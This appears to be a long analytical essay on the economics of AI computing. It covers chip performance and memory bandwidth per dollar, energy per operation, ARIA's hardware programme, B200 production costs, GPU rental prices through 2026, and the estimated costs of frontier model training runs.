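The 22% is an estimate made by dividing the growth in performance by the 14.8% yearly growth in chip prices. The same method gives results within one percentage point of the published per-dollar rates for FP16, FP32 and chips with few 64-bit circuits. The 22% may still be too high, because the chips with many 64-bit circuits include the most expensive ones. None of the per-dollar rates in this table is adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would raise them all slightly.

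These averages don't show the recent decline in Nvidia's 64-bit performance, which peaked in 2022 with the H100 at about 67 trillion operations per second. The B300 has few 64-bit circuits, and no chip in that group exceeds 2 trillion. A laboratory that replaced an H100 with a B300 would pay more for a chip with at most 3% of the peak 64-bit speed. Nvidia has apparently used the space for circuits that handle shorter numbers, which most of its customers want.

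Scientists can still buy chips from other companies. AMD's best chip of 2025 has about 63 times the B300's 64-bit performance. But many programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and moving them takes work. Some calculations can use numbers with fewer bits and still be accurate enough. For the rest, falling prices for AI computing are a poor guide to how well the next machine will perform.

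### The memory gap

A processor can only calculate with numbers that have reached it from memory. To run at full speed, Nvidia's first data-centre GPU, the C870 of 2007, had to do about 4.5 operations for every byte it read. The B200 reads 8 trillion bytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and can do 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it has to do about 280 operations per byte. With 4-bit operations, it has to do more than 1,100 per byte.

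Some jobs use only a small fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. In the simplest case, a language model serving a single user reads all of its weights from memory for each word or part of a word it produces, and does about two operations with each weight. With 16-bit weights, that is about one operation per byte, so the chip runs at less than 1% of its peak arithmetic speed. Operators increase this share by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight many times after reading it. Training also reuses each weight across many examples. For work that allows little reuse, growth in memory bandwidth matters more than growth in arithmetic speed, and bandwidth per dollar has grown by only 8% a year.

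The gap between gains in computing and memory bandwidth per dollar has widened more slowly in the latest generation. The B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the H100, which reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At 2025 prices of $40,000 for a B200 and $26,000 for an H100, a dollar buys about 1.55 times as much bandwidth, not far behind the gain of about 1.8 times that Epoch AI gives for computing. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of chips' ability to run models that counts memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. These totals depend on how many chips companies bought, but they show that counting operations alone can also understate progress.

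Memory may become a larger part of the cost of computing. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the shortage to widen the gap between computing and memory.

### Energy per operation

Chips need less energy for each operation than they used to, but the decline has slowed. According to Zheng and colleagues, the P100 used about 14 joules for a trillion 16-bit operations, the A100 of 2020 used 1.28 and the B200 uses 0.44. The energy fell by 45% a year from the P100 to the A100, a period that includes the arrival of tensor cores, and by 23% a year from the A100 to the B200.

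Summary figures can hide this slowdown. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman) gives a doubling time of two years, which fits the rate in its title. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview still gives 40%, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 29%. For complete AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds a gain of 34% a year, almost entirely from better chips. The recent rate is probably around 30% a year.

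Electricity costs little compared with the chip. Running a B200 at full power costs about $970 a year, against a purchase price of $40,000. This assumes electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 40% added for cooling and power delivery. Energy efficiency matters mainly because it determines how many operations a site can perform with the power it has.

Chips still use far more energy per operation than the physical minimum. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, known as Landauer's limit. The B200 uses 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, about 150 million times as much, though the real margin is smaller because an operation in an ordinary circuit erases many bits. Removing heat from the chip is the more immediate problem, as rated power has risen from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 watts for the B300.

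### ARIA's thousandfold target

ARIA's claim that more performance now costs more holds for the price of a chip but not for the price of an operation. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI calculates that the later chip does 17 times as much computation per dollar. In 2023 Bramhavar, who directs ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, wrote that the exponential growth of digital computing had “clearly ended” because traditional ways of improving hardware had become “economically unviable”. This is easier to defend if he meant shrinking transistors, but buyers were still getting more operations per dollar, and Blackwell brought another large gain soon afterwards.

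His case for new hardware doesn't depend on that claim. One of the ideas that he describes is to let electric currents do the arithmetic. When a voltage V is applied to a resistor with conductance G (the inverse of its resistance), the current is G × V. If several resistors feed the same wire, their currents add up. A grid of resistors can therefore multiply a whole matrix by a list of numbers at once:

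I_i = Σ_j G_ij × V_j

Here the conductances G_ij represent the matrix, the voltages V_j represent the list, and the currents I_i are the results. The calculation happens where the numbers are stored, so they don't have to be fetched from a separate memory. Bramhavar cites proposals that project efficiency gains of more than 1,000 times from this and other physical methods, though with limited precision. That limit is less serious than it once seemed because AI models can tolerate low-precision numbers.

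A thousandfold gain in multiplication, however, cuts the cost of AI by less than a thousandfold, because a complete system also needs memory, networking, power and cooling. If the arithmetic circuits accounted for half of the system's cost, making them free would only halve the total.

Commercial chips will also keep improving while the projects run. At 49% a year, computing per dollar would rise a thousandfold in about 17 years. If ARIA's hardware arrived five years after the programme's start in 2024 and cost a thousandth as much as 2024 chips for the same computation, commercial chips would have improved about sevenfold by then, reducing its advantage to about 140 times. That would still be enormous, but a technology only five times better than 2024 chips would already have fallen behind.

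In September 2026, ARIA reported on the programme's first two years. ARIA had initially funded 12 projects on new kinds of circuits, networking and software for modelling whole systems. It had also begun to compare them continuously with commercial hardware, because its targets were changing. The report gives no measured reduction in cost.

ARIA originally aimed to cut the cost of hardware for training, which Bramhavar considered a neglected area, but its emphasis has shifted. Its new Scaling Inference Lab, with £50 million from ARIA and at least £20 million from a government plan, tests hardware for running finished models. The lab plans to build a new experimental rack (a cabinet of connected machines) every six months and compare it with commercial systems on real work. One of its first clusters tests whether cheap and older GPUs can run a model usefully if each handles one part and passes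 its results on. The others combine different kinds of processors and connect chips through optical switches. These designs are unlikely to cut costs a thousandfold, but they could bring smaller savings much sooner than a new kind of circuit would.

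## What buyers pay for chips and rented computing

A chip usually goes through at least two sales between the factory and the person who trains a model. Nvidia pays suppliers to make it, a cloud company buys it from Nvidia, and a customer rents it from the cloud company by the hour. The third premise, that buyers pay less because operations get cheaper, can fail at either sale, because each seller decides how much of a saving to pass on.

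### What goes into a B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates what Nvidia spends to make one B200, the Blackwell chip with two dies. Few of the inputs are public, so Epoch AI gave each one a plausible range, such as $14 to $17 per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from these ranges. The table's last column compares each cost with $35,000, the midpoint of the $30,000 to $40,000 that buyers reportedly pay.

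| Component | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% | 8.3% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3.1% |
| Losses in packaging | $1,000 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% | 1.4% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% | 18% |

Packaging losses are expensive because each package that fails its final test wastes two good dies and 192 gigabytes of memory. If 79% of packages pass, the dies and memory for each working chip cost about $4,800 ($3,800 ÷ 0.79), which is about $1,000 more than if every package passed. Epoch AI is unsure of this yield and estimates the loss at $420 to $1,700.

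The logic dies, which contain the transistors that do the arithmetic, make up 2 to 3% of the price. Halving their cost would save Nvidia $450, or between 1.1 and 1.5% of what a buyer pays. Including the dies lost in failed packages raises the saving to just under 2%. The 30% increase in cost per transistor that the highest reports imply for TSMC's N2 node would have a similarly small effect, adding about $270 to the cost of a chip like this one.

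This assumes that Nvidia changes its price by the same number of dollars as its cost. If it kept its percentage margin fixed instead, a $450 saving that cut production cost by 7% would also cut the price by 7%, saving the buyer more than $2,000. Memory chips also consist largely of transistors, though other companies make them on other production lines. Counting memory along with logic brings the share to between 10 and 13% of the price.

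At the reported prices, Nvidia keeps about 80% of the B200's price after paying for production. However, Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the B200, and it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, where its margin is probably lower. Epoch AI also leaves out the cost of designing the chip and writing its software, which Nvidia has to recover from sales.

NVIDIA's accounts show roughly how much these omissions matter. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the company reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 74.8% across all its products. Its operating expenses, which include research and design, were $9.2 billion, or 8% of its $115.8 billion revenue. That left 67% of revenue as operating income.

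### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI also estimated component costs for all the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Memory's share of these costs rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed at 13% to 14%. The estimates are uncertain enough that memory's share could instead have fallen, from as much as 62% to as little as 54%, but only if the first estimate was too low and the second too high.

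Newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200, a version of the H100 with extra memory. The four companies spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

In late 2024 the scarcest input was packaging, the step that joins logic dies and memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates cited by Epoch AI. As packaging became easier to get, memory ran short. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), new American export rules cut off Chinese buyers of high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2024, but by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using nearly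 all of the supply. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and all three had effectively sold out. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Advanced logic was easier to obtain than advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory because the four designers could outbid the makers of phone and PC chips for it. In 2025 they took only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic wafers. They took over 90% of the packaging and memory, so to get more they had to wait for new capacity. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to continue through 2027. It also expected logic to become a more serious constraint, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses the 3 nm process and AI chips will need a larger share of those wafers.

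Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs on orders it accepted at earlier prices, and that it expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter. Nvidia plans new prices for the financial year that begins in early 2027 to recover part of those added costs. It hasn't said how much prices will rise or on which products.

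### Rents fell for two years, then rose

Most companies that use AI chips rent at least some of them from large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft or from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in GPUs. Renters pay by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about the rates in their contracts.

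By SemiAnalysis' figures, the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $2.00 at the end of 2024 and $1.70 in October 2025. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the rent then rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 by March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling, because Blackwell chips do the same work at lower cost. If the rent had fallen in line with the 49% yearly gain in chips' performance per dollar, it would have been about $1.44 in March.

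SemiAnalysis blames a surge in use, mainly from programs that call AI models many times to complete long tasks, and from people generating images and video. Supply also grew more slowly than cloud companies had planned. Ordinary memory chips, which every server needs alongside its GPUs, cost four to five times as much in early 2026 as a year before, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in a tight market, but other trackers also found large increases later in the year.

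According to Silicon Data, which publishes a competing index, the hourly price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in early August, and that of a B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, as reported in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). A B200 in August cost about 2.8 times as much per hour as an H100 in January but is only about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a customer who switched between those dates got almost a fifth less computing per dollar. Only a customer whose model could use the B200's 4-bit circuits, which the H100 lacks, would have gotten more computing per dollar.

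Rents rose again in the autumn. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks prices that 75 providers post publicly. In early November, the median price for on-demand rental, which requires no commitment from the customer, was $3.92 for an H100 and $7.99 for a B200. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing, reported that the same index was at $3.38 and $6.22 in August, so the medians rose 16% and 28% in three months. Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, raised its on-demand prices by 17 to 21% on 1 October, according to *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). At the end of November, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the B200 at $9.52.

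### Why price indexes disagree

In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds with the median of 36 advertised rates. The index was $2.74 an hour, and the advertised median was $3.53, or 29% higher. The other readings from the second half of 2026 differ even more.

| Date (2026) | What the figure measures | H100, per hour | B200, per hour | Source |
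|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Silicon Data index | nearly $3.00 | $5.50–5.80 | World Journal |
| 1 October | Nebius list price, on demand | $4.50 | $8.50 | Asianet Newsable |
| 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | – | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October | Median advertised rate, on demand | $3.53 | – | EconoTimes |
| Early November | Median posted price, reserved | $3.26 | – | Sarı |
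| Early November | Median posted price, on demand | $3.92 | $7.99 | Sarı |
| 28 November | Implied rental price | – | $9.52 | EconoTimes |

Contract length explains part of the spread in prices. Customers who reserve a chip for months or years usually pay less per hour than those who rent on demand. Providers typically keep their on-demand price fixed until their machines are nearly empty or nearly full. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an unchanged on-demand range of $2.20 to $3.00 for an H100 from October 2025 to January 2026, then "Sold Out" from February to April. These on-demand figures show none of the rise in one-year contract prices.

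Prices also vary widely between providers. Sarı found the H200 listed for $2.09 an hour at Beam and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, though these prices include different machines and services. A median gives each provider the same weight, however few chips it rents out. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to larger rentals, and SemiAnalysis' composite gives more weight to the largest cloud companies. Private contracts account for most rentals by value, but Sarı's index excludes them.

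A change in the mix of chips can raise the median rental price. Sarı's median for the newest group of GPUs, which includes the B200, the B300, AMD's MI300X and the much cheaper RTX 5090 gaming card, rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. In October 2024 the B200 had barely reached the rental market, and the B300 and RTX 5090 had not come out, so the starting figure must come almost entirely from the MI300X, which still rents for only $2.92. Most of the 157% rise therefore comes from new chips entering the group.

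Growth rates also depend on the starting date, because short-term prices swing widely. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that the B200's price rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later on an index published by the data company Ornn. Two reports of the same Ornn data also differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, whereas the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143%. One of the two outlets has probably mislabelled its figures, because the increases in the Russian article range from 9% for the old A100 to 143%, and Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents exceeded the level expected if chips lost value steadily over six years.

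The exchange operator CME planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rental prices in October 2026, which would let AI companies protect themselves against price rises. According to Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026), the American regulator extended its review into November, partly to examine whether the underlying prices are reliable and how easily traders could manipulate them. In December, Compute Desk (2026) announced similar futures on an exchange in the European Union, based on private deals for large reserved blocks of chips. New daily prices from S&P Global Energy instead cover publicly available on-demand and interruptible rentals, so the two sets of prices could easily diverge.

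The average customer's price changes more slowly than any of these indexes because long contracts keep the old price until they expire, and it can then rise sharply on renewal. The chief executive of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others, said its cloud providers wanted about 94% more for B200s when its contracts came up for renewal in October, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026).

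### How better chips and higher rents can coexist

Once a cloud company owns a GPU, running it costs very little. Electricity for a B200 costs about 11 cents an hour, so the owner is better off renting it out at almost any price than leaving it idle. The chip's purchase price has no direct effect on the rent. Because the number of chips is also fixed in the short run, demand sets the rent. In June 2026, Baseten's chief executive put the wait for 1,000 new GPUs at 12 to 15 months.

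Suppose 1,000 GPUs are for rent, and customers want 1,000 at $2 an hour. A popular new AI product raises the number they want at that price to 1,300. Since no more chips can arrive for a year, the rent rises until customers want only 1,000 again. If that happens at $4, the rent has doubled even though chips cost no more to make. Rents for older chips rise too, because customers who can't get a B200 will take an H100.

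World Journal suggests that greater efficiency helped push rents up through the rebound effect, also called the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. The same could happen with GPUs, but only under a certain condition.

Let r be the rent for a chip-hour and a the amount of useful work a chip does in that hour, so that a unit of work costs r ÷ a. Let H be the fixed number of chip-hours for rent. If the amount of work that customers want depends on its price with an elasticity ε (roughly, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%), then supply equals demand when

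a × H = k × (r ÷ a)^(−ε)

where k stands for everything else that affects demand. Solving for the rent gives

r = (k ÷ H)^(1/ε) × a^((ε − 1)/ε)

More efficient software raises chip rents only when ε, the price elasticity of demand for computing work, is greater than 1. If ε is 2 and the supply of chips is fixed, software that doubles the work done per chip-hour raises the rent by 41%. Customers still benefit, because each unit of work costs them 29% less. If ε is 0.5, the same software halves the rent, because customers want little extra work and would need fewer chip-hours at the old rent.

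The same condition determines whether total spending rises or falls over a longer period, when manufacturers can supply more chips. If the price of an operation halves and ε is 1.5, customers use 2.8 times as much computing and spend 41% more in total. If ε is 0.5, they use 41% more and spend 29% less. Even when total spending rises, each customer could still do last year's work for less.

Rents alone can't show which case applies, because a rise in k has the same effect as a high ε. People may be using more computing because AI work got cheaper, or because AI models can now do jobs they couldn't do before at any price. SemiAnalysis favours the second explanation. It calls demand relatively inelastic for now, with customers willing to keep renting at much higher prices, because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. That estimate rests largely on its own experience as a heavy user.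 But if it is right about elasticity, the Jevons explanation fails, at least in the short run, and rents rose despite greater efficiency. Tunguz also links jumps in the B200's rent to the release of new models, which would fit a rise in k. But developers release major models so often that some releases would fall close to a price jump by chance.

### How long the shortage could last

GPU rents have spiked before. During the shortage of 2023, providers pressed customers to sign contracts of three to five years at more than $4 an hour, often with half or all of the money up front. A year later, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, they were offering long contracts from $2.85. Customers who had signed during the shortage to secure GPUs had committed to much higher prices than their competitors could now get.

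Rents could fall again. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, and TSMC eased the packaging shortage in about a year by nearly doubling its capacity. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of purchases from its suppliers, more than half of it for the next financial year, when it expects revenue to grow by 75%. Even if part of this growth comes from higher prices, many more chips will reach the market. Some of today's demand may also be precautionary. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies ordering hardware early because they expect prices to rise. This worsens the shortage for now, but could leave them with too many chips if their customers' needs grow more slowly than they expect. Investors seem worried about this. Asianet Newsable reported in October that neocloud shares had fallen sharply, even though rents were rising.

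Memory is the main reason to expect a longer shortage. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, they have sold what they can produce, and new factories take years to build. If memory becomes plentiful, advanced logic may run short next. AI developers are also holding on to old chips, so those chips won't be available to anyone else when the next generation arrives. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts for up to four more years, at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

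Rents could therefore fall during 2027 only if demand weakens, because memory makers can't expand fast enough to bring them down. After that, a fall is likely, judging by what happened in 2023 and with packaging, though nobody can date it with much confidence. Akash Network, which sells computing, suggests that rents for newer chips could rise by another 10 to 20% in 2027, but its figures are scenarios that aren't based on a model of supply.

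Nvidia's high margin could easily outlast the shortage. Its gross margin was 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025, when H100 rental prices were at their lowest, and 74.8% a year later, after those prices had risen steeply. The margin seems to depend more on how few alternatives buyers have than on the rental market. Google and Amazon already design their own chips, and if these became good substitutes for more customers, Nvidia might have to accept a lower margin to keep its sales. When an analyst asked whether it would do so, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, avoided a direct answer.

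## The cost of a frontier training run

The fourth premise, that the price of computing falls at least as fast as the need for it grows, is false for the largest AI models, whose training compute has grown much faster than computing per dollar. Whether developers can keep paying is a separate question that depends on the cost of a run, their other expenses, and who funds them.

### Pricing one run

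The price of a training run can be calculated from the number of operations it needs, the peak speed of the chips, the share of that speed the run achieves on average (its utilisation), and the hourly price of a chip.

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. On chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, and at 40% utilisation, that would take about 350 million chip-hours, or 145 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $0.7 billion. This is only an illustration with round numbers, and xAI trained the model in its own data centre. At $3.92, the price cloud companies typically posted for an H100 in November 2026, the run would cost $1.4 billion. With 8-bit numbers, it would need about half as many hours.

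Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It got the same cost from rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour as from the value that purchased chips lose during the run, plus electricity. This agreement is little evidence that the number of hours is right, because both methods use the same figure, which Epoch AI inferred largely from xAI's vague public statements. Dividing the estimated operations by the hours gives an average speed of 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15 to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Either xAI did much of the work with numbers shorter than 16 bits, or the estimate of operations or hours is off.

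Electricity was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at its assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The baseline study

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of training costs. It covers 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each of which ranked among the top ten in training compute when it was released, and estimates their costs in three ways.

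Their preferred method charges each run only for the value its machines lose while they work on it. This is the amortised cost:

amortised cost ≈ V × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here V is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the server and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 comes from assuming that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve, which leaves a chip worth 72% of its price after one year. For example, a $30,000 chip comes to about $61,000 of equipment when servers and networking are included using Cottier and colleagues' factors. That equipment loses about $2.20 of value per hour when new and $1.60 a year later, close to the $2 rent in the illustration.

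The second method multiplies chip-hours by cloud companies' published rental prices. Its estimates were about twice as high as the first method's on average, because large developers either own their chips or negotiate better prices. The third adds researchers' pay and the computing used for experiments, but it needs so much information that Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models.

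By the first method, the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). The most expensive model in the study was OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million. Buying the machines that trained it would have cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. A company that owns or can rent such machines can therefore train a model for a small fraction of what a newcomer would have to invest.

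On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of the final run, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Over the whole development of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost, hardware for 47 to 64% and energy for 2 to 6%. AI chips made up roughly a quarter of the total, so halving their price would have cut development costs by only about an eighth.

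The staff figures are rough because Cottier and colleagues guessed how much time each contributor listed in the published papers had spent on the model. Gemini Ultra, with 941 listed contributors, had the highest figure. The researchers warn against assuming that later models have the same split between staff and other costs.

### Two forecasts

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4 and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The trend implied about $310 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. By July 2026 the trend had reached $740 million, while the costliest known run was still close to Grok 4, at about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to a chart of Epoch AI's database in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

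Costs may still be rising, but no public estimate exists for the closed models that the leading developers released in 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The machines for a much larger run already exist. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running it at full capacity for ninety days would provide about 13 times the chip-hours of Grok 4, worth $6.5 billion at $2 an hour. A developer may well have spent more than $1 billion on a training run already, but the forecast could still appear wrong from public records because nobody outside the company knows the cost.

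Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expected costs to rise much faster. In 2023 he forecast a $10 billion model by 2025. In an April 2024 interview cited by Cottier and colleagues, he expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

The largest known run of 2024 was for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million, but the upper ends allow $1 billion. The figure of $10 billion for one model in 2025 was clearly too high. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion that year on all its computing, including serving customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). OpenAI's projected spending for the year on computing for research and training was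 about $9 billion.

Amodei's forecast looks more accurate if he meant the price of the machines. At $61,000 per chip, the cluster for GPT-4.5 would have cost $2.4 billion to $6.1 billion, and a cluster of 165,000 chips would have cost about $10 billion.

### Why costs grow more slowly than computing

Training compute grows about fivefold a year, while costs grow 2.4-fold, according to Cottier and colleagues. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that a dollar buys 2.1 times as much computing each year, a faster improvement than any measured for chips. Even if training compute grows only fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the result is 1.7 times.

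The two rates cover different sets of models. The rate of 5 is for frontier language models since 2020, while the rate of 2.4 is for frontier models of every kind since 2016, including AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. Many of the models in the cost study were trained on Google's TPU chips. Google doesn't sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Without the TPU-trained models, the cost growth rate rises from 2.4 to about 3.

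| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4 times |
| Cottier and colleagues | The same, without TPUs | 3.0 times |
| Cottier and colleagues | Cloud rents | 2.5 times |
| Cottier and colleagues | Purchase price of the hardware | 2.5 times |
| Cottier and Rahman | Largest models | 2.8 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier models | 3.5 times |

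The fifth row converts a doubling time from *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024). The most recent rate for language models, 3.5 times a year, is the right one to compare with the fivefold growth in computing, and the two are consistent with the measured improvement in chips. The choice of rate matters a great deal for forecasts, because over five years, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies costs by 80 and growth of 3.5 times a year multiplies them by 525.

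According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier language models' training runs has also grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. That leaves growth of about 3.6 times a year in the computing power used at any moment. Since the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.49 times a year, the value of the machines used for a run must grow about 2.4 times a year. Cottier and colleagues found similar growth in purchase prices, although their data cover an earlier period.

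### What the final run leaves out

All these estimates cover the final run, which produces the released model. Before that, a developer runs many smaller experiments, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases.

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with the total three companies spent on computing for research and development. They took OpenAI's spending from press reports, and that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies published before listing their shares. They estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula above, repeatedly drawing the utilisation and the hourly price from plausible ranges.

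| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These companies spent between 4 and 10 times as much on research and development computing as on their final training runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a factor of only 1.2 to 4 for developing a single model. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a company's total also includes basic research and abandoned projects, but they suggest the older study understated the cost of experiments.

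The shares are uncertain. OpenAI's total comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so its last quarter is a projection, and Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

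Denain and Wu also asked whether followers can skip some of the experiments, since they can copy what works. If so, a rival could match a frontier model for much less than its developer spent. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Reinforcement learning makes the final run more expensive. In this phase, the model attempts many tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation in their main text, but only 1 to 10% in their appendix. If half of the operations in the illustration above ran at 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the run would need about 870 million chip-hours and cost $1.7 billion, two and a half times as much.

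After training, the developer has to run the model for its users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on this in 2024, on top of the $5 billion for research and training. At Anthropic, research and training still take most of the computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for at most $640 million, and training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude for at least $5.93 billion.

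For a company with too few chips, a training run costs the revenue the chips could have earned, as well as their rent. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. It took in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving them. At that rate, $0.7 billion of chip time could have brought in $4.8 billion. The average probably overstates what additional customers would have paid, and Anthropic owes part of its revenue to the companies that resell Claude.

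### A smaller run and a larger bill

GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows why the final run can be a misleading measure. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and another such step would have required about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

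GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then focused on post-training, which follows the initial training on a large collection of text and includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argues that post-training brought larger gains at the time, but that OpenAI had not yet learned how to use as much computing for it as for the initial training.

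OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more computing than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI could scale up post-training, but OpenAI hasn't published the information needed to check this.

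### Who can afford it

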